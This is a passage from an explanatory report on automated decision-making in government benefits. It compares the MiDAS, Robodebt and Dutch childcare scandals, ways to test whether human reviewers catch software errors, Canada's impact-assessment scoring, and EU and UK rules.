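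The model was only part of the cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and parents with minor paperwork errors could have to repay a full year's benefit. By early estimates, the scandal harmed about 26,000 parents. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

| | Michigan | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
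|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Mostly preset rules | Arithmetic, not AI | A model that learned from past cases |
| Degree of automation | The system made most fraud findings alone | The system raised debts unless the person disproved them | The model chose whom to check, and officials decided |
| Main safeguards missing | Effective notice, and review of the evidence before a penalty | A lawful method, and a response when appeals succeeded | A test for discrimination, reasons for each score, and proportionate penalties |
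| Would an official's signature have been enough? | No, since 44% of findings with staff involved were wrong | No, because an official using the same formula would have reached the same debt | No, because officials already signed |

A rule covering only fully automated decisions would have missed the Dutch model, and one covering only AI would have missed Robodebt and probably much of MiDAS. The safeguards each programme lacked also had little to do with how automated it was. For example, a lawyer with the power to stop Robodebt would have helped far more than extra clerks.

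### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they fail because people cannot do what the policies expect. People wrongly defer to the software in some cases and wrongly override it in others. Green notes that American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, typically in harmful ways, and that human discretion can add new bias to a decision.

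Green also argues that requiring a human to decide makes a flawed tool look acceptable, because the human seems to be a safeguard against its mistakes. The requirement lets agencies shift blame as well. If a benefits agency buys a poor model and requires examiners to approve each result, it can blame the examiner for a wrongful refusal, even if the examiner had only four minutes and no access to the model. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

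Experiments since 2021 weaken the first part of Green's argument. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's study improved on the score, and the law students who used the court tool caught most of its errors. Defenders of human review can argue that it works when reviewers have enough time, the underlying evidence, the authority to disagree and feedback on their past decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong and a guarantee that overriding the system will not hurt reviewers' careers by counting against a productivity target.

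Green's criticism of the policies still holds under this reply, because most of them require a human without requiring those conditions. So does his main demand, that an agency should have evidence that its reviewers can correct the tool. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence an agency needs before launch. Green's standard would stop many harmful tools, but it could also have delayed the child protection score, whose benefits became clear only when real teams used it. A randomised pilot with close monitoring seems a fair compromise for a tool of that kind.

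### Measuring whether review works

Each of these conditions leaves traces that an agency can record.

| Condition | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each case, compared with the length of the file | Reviewers finish faster than anyone could read the key documents |
| Evidence | How often reviewers open the source behind a recommendation | Reviewers approve most results without opening anything |
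| Authority | Extra steps needed to override, and what happens to staff who do it often | Overrides lower a reviewer's productivity score |
| Feedback | Share of appeal and audit results that reach the original reviewer | Reviewers never learn which of their decisions were wrong |
| Skill | Share of planted errors that reviewers correct | Reviewers miss errors that they catch when working without the tool |

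This table omits the override rate because it is 100% minus the acceptance rate and is equally uninformative by itself. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in each of three offices, and the examiners in each office override 20 of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 20 |
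| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 80 | 40 |

An override rate alone does not show whether human review makes a tool safer. All three offices have a rate of 2%, but review is perfect in Office A, misses four out of five errors in Office B, and doubles the number of wrong decisions in Office C. A high rate would be just as ambiguous. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges who received recommendations from one pretrial risk tool followed them 70% of the time, but this figure does not show whether they were right to reject the other 30%. A sudden change in an office's override rate is still worth investigating, because the tool may have developed a fault or reviewers may have stopped checking.

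An agency has to know the right answer to interpret overrides. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether automation has unduly influenced someone when people disagree about the correct outcome, as they often do about fairness. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by planting errors. It takes closed cases on which several experienced officials agree, replaces the tool's output with a wrong one, and puts the cases into the ordinary queue. It removes them before any letter goes out.

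The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. If the tool summarises evidence, some test summaries should leave out a decisive record, because reviewers who catch only absurd mistakes may miss plausible omissions. The agency should also include cases with correct output to measure how often reviewers overturn good advice. It should keep planted errors rare and tell staff only that tests happen occasionally, because reviewers who expect a mistake in every tenth file will check more carefully than usual. Staff may resent the tests if managers use them to punish individuals, so the agency should report results by office and use them to fix reviewers' screens, training or workload.

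Reviewing 100 planted cases a year, at one hour each, would take less than 0.2% of examiners' time at the office in the queue example, which has 1,200 examiner hours a week. If examiners caught 60 of 100 errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish an office that catches most errors from one that catches few.

The agency can then work out whether review catches enough. Suppose a tool's recommendations are wrong in 5% of 100,000 claims, and examiners without the tool get 3% wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of the tool's 5,000 errors, 2,000 remain, which is better than the 3,000 under the manual process. If they correct only 30%, 3,500 remain, and claimants were better off before. The break-even point is:

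share of errors caught = 1 − (manual error rate ÷ tool error rate) = 1 − (3% ÷ 5%) = 40%

This assumes that reviewers never overturn correct advice and that all errors are equally harmful, so a real agency would want a margin above 40%. It would also need an accurate manual error rate, which most agencies would have to measure first.

Of the errors planted in summaries, examiners would probably find omitted records the hardest to catch. If the software linked each statement to its page in the file, as the Los Angeles court tool does, examiners could check for wrong statements but would still miss omissions. To catch omissions, they would need the agency to give them time to read more of the file.

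## Tiered rules in Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to Canada's federal departments since April 2020. It uses a scored questionnaire to assign software to one of four levels, and duties increase with the level. The Secretariat sets rules for how the government runs internally, much as OMB does in the United States. The EU and the UK also vary duties with risk, but they use different dividing lines.

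### What Canada's directive covers

The directive applies when software makes an administrative decision or helps an officer make one. An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, a visa or a public service job. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary during the process, even if the officer makes the final decision. It therefore covers the evidence summary, which might not meet OMB's principal-basis test. It also covers a model that sorts applications by criteria it learned from data.

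The software does not have to be AI, either. Michigan's fraud detection system, which used preset rules, would have been in scope. Robodebt is a harder case, because the guide excludes software that automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a law. But Robodebt's method of averaging income came from officials, not from the law, and the guide includes software that relies on criteria people developed using their own judgment. The argument for including such a scheme is therefore stronger than the argument for excluding it.

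Clerical work is out of scope. The guide's examples include checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, filtering spam, and applying an age limit that a regulation states clearly. Pilots are in scope if their results contribute to decisions about real people, so a one-office trial of the matching tool on real disability claims would need a full assessment in Canada. OMB, by contrast, exempts small certified pilots from its minimum practices.

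The directive has large gaps, however. It applies to about 97 institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the national child benefit. It also exempts systems acquired before April 2020 until departments significantly modify them. National security systems are exempt too, though the government encourages departments to comply as far as they can.

### How the questionnaire produces a level

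A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it begins to design a system and again before launch, then publishes the final results. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to at most 77.

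If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

- **Level I:** 0% to 25%, little or no impact
- **Level II:** 26% to 50%, moderate impact
- **Level III:** 51% to 75%, high impact
- **Level IV:** 76% to 100%, very high impact

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use a tool that summarizes evidence for disability claims. The maximum scores below are current, but the tool's points are invented.

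| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Evidence summary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **87 (51.5%)** |

With few mitigation points, the tool is at Level III. One of the impact questions is whether the system will make decisions or assessments that require judgment or discretion. The department answered yes because the software chooses which medical evidence an examiner sees first. A colleague argues that the answer should be no because the software only condenses documents. Both answers are defensible. If a yes is worth three points, changing it to no lowers the score to 84, or 49.7%, and the same software drops to Level II.

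Mitigation can have a larger effect. If the department keeps its original answer but earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls from 87 to about 74, or 43.8%, which is also Level II. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III. The department might earn the 62nd point just by publishing an existing document.

### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the directive set these duties:

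| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
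| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department publishes a general account of how the system reaches common results, while at higher levels it explains individual decisions to people who are refused a benefit. The Secretariat amended the directive again in June 2025, but its guidance still describes requirements that increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for example, requires expert review from Level II upwards.

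At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A tool that officials score too low therefore still undergoes some testing, whereas a US agency that decides a tool is not high-impact does not have to follow any of OMB's minimum practices for it. These shared duties may protect people more than the distinctions between the upper levels do.

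Moving the evidence summary from Level III to Level II would remove the training courses, the senior official's approval and the rule that a human must make the final decision. Under the department's own plan, an examiner would still sign each claim. If the department later let the software refuse claims, it would have to update the assessment, because that would change the system's function.

### One published assessment

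Canadian departments publish their answers on the Open Government Portal, where Veterans Affairs Canada has posted assessments of tools for disability and mental health benefits. Outsiders can check the scoring, which they cannot do with the short entries in US inventories.

One of these assessments concerns employment insurance, which supports people who have lost their jobs. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, about 300,000 times a year and more than 1.7 million times during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers concentrate on the others.

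The model scored 30 of the 126 points that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had set as the maximum in the version then in use. That was 24%, or Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information or connected to other systems. The questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, the score for "little to no impact."

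Two of the department's answers are open to challenge. In one, it described the system as partial automation that supports an officer. That is accurate for the cases officers review, but nobody reviews a closed case unless it is picked in a random spot check or the claimant asks about it. For all other closed cases, the software in effect decides that no recalculation is needed.

The department also expected little effect on economic interests, although it said the worst outcome would be for the model to mark a case as unchanged when the person is owed a higher benefit. It reported that the model identifies cases with no change "at a rate of 90%," which is ambiguous. If it means that one closed case in ten should have led to a change, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. If it means that the model finds 90% of the cases that truly need no change, the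 number of errors could be much lower.

The department's reasons do little to resolve these doubts, because it gave the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload when asked to justify its answers on rights, on equality and on how long the effects would last. Three more points would have raised the score to 26% and put the system in Level II, which required an outside expert and a notice to claimants. Level I may still have been reasonable because claimants could ask for a recalculation, but few would have known to ask, since they received no individual notice that software might have closed their case.

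### Problems with self-scoring

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the questionnaire for asking subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high. It also criticises the mitigation questions for asking whether a department has documented processes but not for the design details that might cause harm. The employment insurance assessment supports both criticisms. It lists the stakes as not very high and the clients, people claiming unemployment benefits, as not particularly vulnerable.

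The Secretariat has since improved the questions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) no longer includes the question about stakes. Departments must now estimate the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. That question would have been useful for the closed recalculations. Departments must also consider whether any variables act as proxies for protected characteristics and whether staff have been trained on automation bias. Many answers now need a written explanation. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat's team calls the tool a work in progress.

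The scoring still has two weaknesses that better wording cannot fix. First, the department adds up its points, so low scores in some areas can offset a very serious effect on people. The impact section is worth 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst answer to every impact question would need another 34 points from other sections to reach Level III, where a human must make the final decision. Most benefits tools would get many of those points by using personal data. But the requirement for a human decision-maker should depend on what a person could lose, and a department could avoid that requirement by using simpler data.

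Second, the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A department that has not looked for a problem can therefore score lower than one that looked and found it. The 2025 wording reduces the incentive not to look for some questions by adding "unsure" as an answer and making the department explain why. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until the department has evidence.

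*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, points out that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives. Canadian departments have an incentive to score low, because they fill in the questionnaire themselves and must meet the stricter requirements that come with a higher level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also identified gaps in transparency and accountability, and objected that the directive excluded internal services. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments extended the directive to those services and required departments to publish their assessments and expert reviews before launch. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed in part to increase and verify compliance,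 which suggests that the Secretariat was not confident that departments were following the rules.

The draft amendments from that review, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have made departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct the system. Outside experts would have reviewed the impact assessment as well as the software. Expert review would be a good check on self-scoring, but Level I systems get none, so a department that scores a tool far too low would also avoid the people most likely to notice the error.

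### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes its heaviest continuing duties on high-risk systems. It requires some other systems, including chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and places few or no requirements on most of the rest. The rules for a tool that helps decide benefit claims depend mainly on whether it is high-risk.

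Annex III of the Act lists the intended purposes that make an AI system high-risk. They include public authorities' use of AI to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers certain uses in hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the systems, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An authority using a high-risk system must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people when it makes or assists in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most listed systems, as CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) explains.

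Article 6(3) releases a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
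4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their health, finances or behaviour. The table applies these rules to the tools in a disability programme, based on an interpretation of the text rather than on rulings.

| Tool | Relevant rule | Likely result |
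|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | Narrow procedural task | Released |
| Software that checks a finished draft decision | Improves completed work | Released |
| Document search | Preparatory task | Released |
| Evidence summary | Preparatory task, unless it evaluates the claimant's health | Uncertain |
| Score predicting an award | Profiling | High-risk if the purpose includes evaluating eligibility |
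| Tool matching a claimant to a listed impairment | Profiling | High-risk |

This is close to the distinction Stanford RegLab wanted between back-office tools and those that affect decisions. The profiling rule also stops suppliers from describing an influential score as mere preparation. Summary tools are still hard to classify, because suppliers could use that label both for software that arranges records by date, which does not seem to evaluate anyone, and for software that reports "limited evidence of severe pain", which probably does.

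The supplier, not the benefits agency, makes this classification. If it concludes that Article 6(3) applies, it must document its reasons and, under the Act as adopted in 2024, register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the reasons and overrule the classification. A supplier knows the software better than an agency does, but not whether examiners will read the full file or only the summary. The Act partly addresses this by treating an agency as the supplier if the agency changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

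The Act also covers less software than Canada's directive because, like OMB's memorandum, it does not treat software as AI if people wrote all of its rules.

Agencies have more time to prepare than the Act first allowed. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a programme to lighten regulatory burdens, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities were already using have until August 2030 to comply. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but it missed the deadline. Clear examples would help most in deciding whether systems that produce summaries are high-risk.

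Data protection law applies alongside the AI Act, so Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts fully automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that human oversight of any automated decision should be proportionate to its risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones for other processing.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

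The UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new rules, which came into force on 5 February 2026. They apply to a "significant" decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, if it is taken without "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

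Article 22 had prohibited most of these decisions, but organisations can now generally make them if they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation but cannot use that power to remove them.

Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation can base a fully automated significant decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A council that uses software to refuse housing support because an applicant's income is too high needs only an ordinary legal basis and the four safeguards. A council that uses software to cut a disabled resident's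 care hours relies on health data, so it must also meet the stricter conditions.

The two tiers depend on the type of data, not on what the person could lose. A family refused housing support may suffer more than someone whose care falls by an hour a week. The stricter tier makes more sense as protection against discrimination and misuse of intimate information than as a measure of harm.

An agency can avoid the new rules by involving a person meaningfully, so their reach depends largely on what counts as meaningful involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), written by the London local government innovation body LOTI with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, has drafted guidance to clarify what counts as a solely automated decision, according to its impact assessment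 (ICO, 2026). Another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, reads the draft as ruling out rubber-stamping. None of this requires an agency to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. An examiner who carefully reads an incomplete summary might well count as meaningfully involved.

LOTI notes that assistive tools are still often subject to transparency and human review requirements under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. One such rule is a standard for publishing records of algorithmic tools, and whether it covers a tool depends on how an organisation uses it. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*, software that turns images into text is probably out of scope if a department uses it to digitise an archive, but might be in scope if the department uses it on paper application forms.

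### How the three compare with M-25-21

| | Canada's directive | EU AI Act | UK Act of 2025 | US M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Software makes or supports an administrative decision | AI has a listed purpose, such as evaluating eligibility for benefits | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect |
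| Are assistive tools covered? | Yes, including summaries | Yes, unless Article 6(3) releases them | No, if a person is meaningfully involved | Only if their output is a principal basis |
| Number of steps | Four levels | Four broad classes, but benefits tools are mostly either high-risk or not | Two, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | One threshold |
| Who classifies | The department | The supplier, subject to regulators | The organisation responsible for the decision, subject to the regulator and courts | The agency |
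| Can a person demand human intervention? | No general right, but a human decides at Levels III and IV | Not under this Act, though the GDPR can provide it | Yes, for a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No opt-out, but human review and appeal "when appropriate" |

If a software-generated summary left out a surgeon's note and an examiner refused the claim, Canada would have required the department to assess and test the software, whatever the examiner's role. In the EU, the claimant's protection under the AI Act would depend on whether the supplier had correctly classed the summary as preparatory. In the UK, the claimant could not use the new right to human intervention if the examiner had been meaningfully involved. A US agency would have to decide whether the summary was a principal basis for the refusal. If software cut someone's home-care hours with no official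 involved, the UK Act would give that person the clearest right to human intervention. OMB's memorandum would not apply if a US state made the cut.

Canada's directive covers the widest range of assistive tools, but like OMB's memorandum it is an instruction from the government to its own departments. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that ignores it. The EU and UK rules are legislation, and regulators outside the agency can investigate and impose penalties. A claimant in Canada may have the best account of how a tool works, because the department had to publish one. But the claimant would usually have to challenge the decision through an ordinary appeal or under general administrative law.
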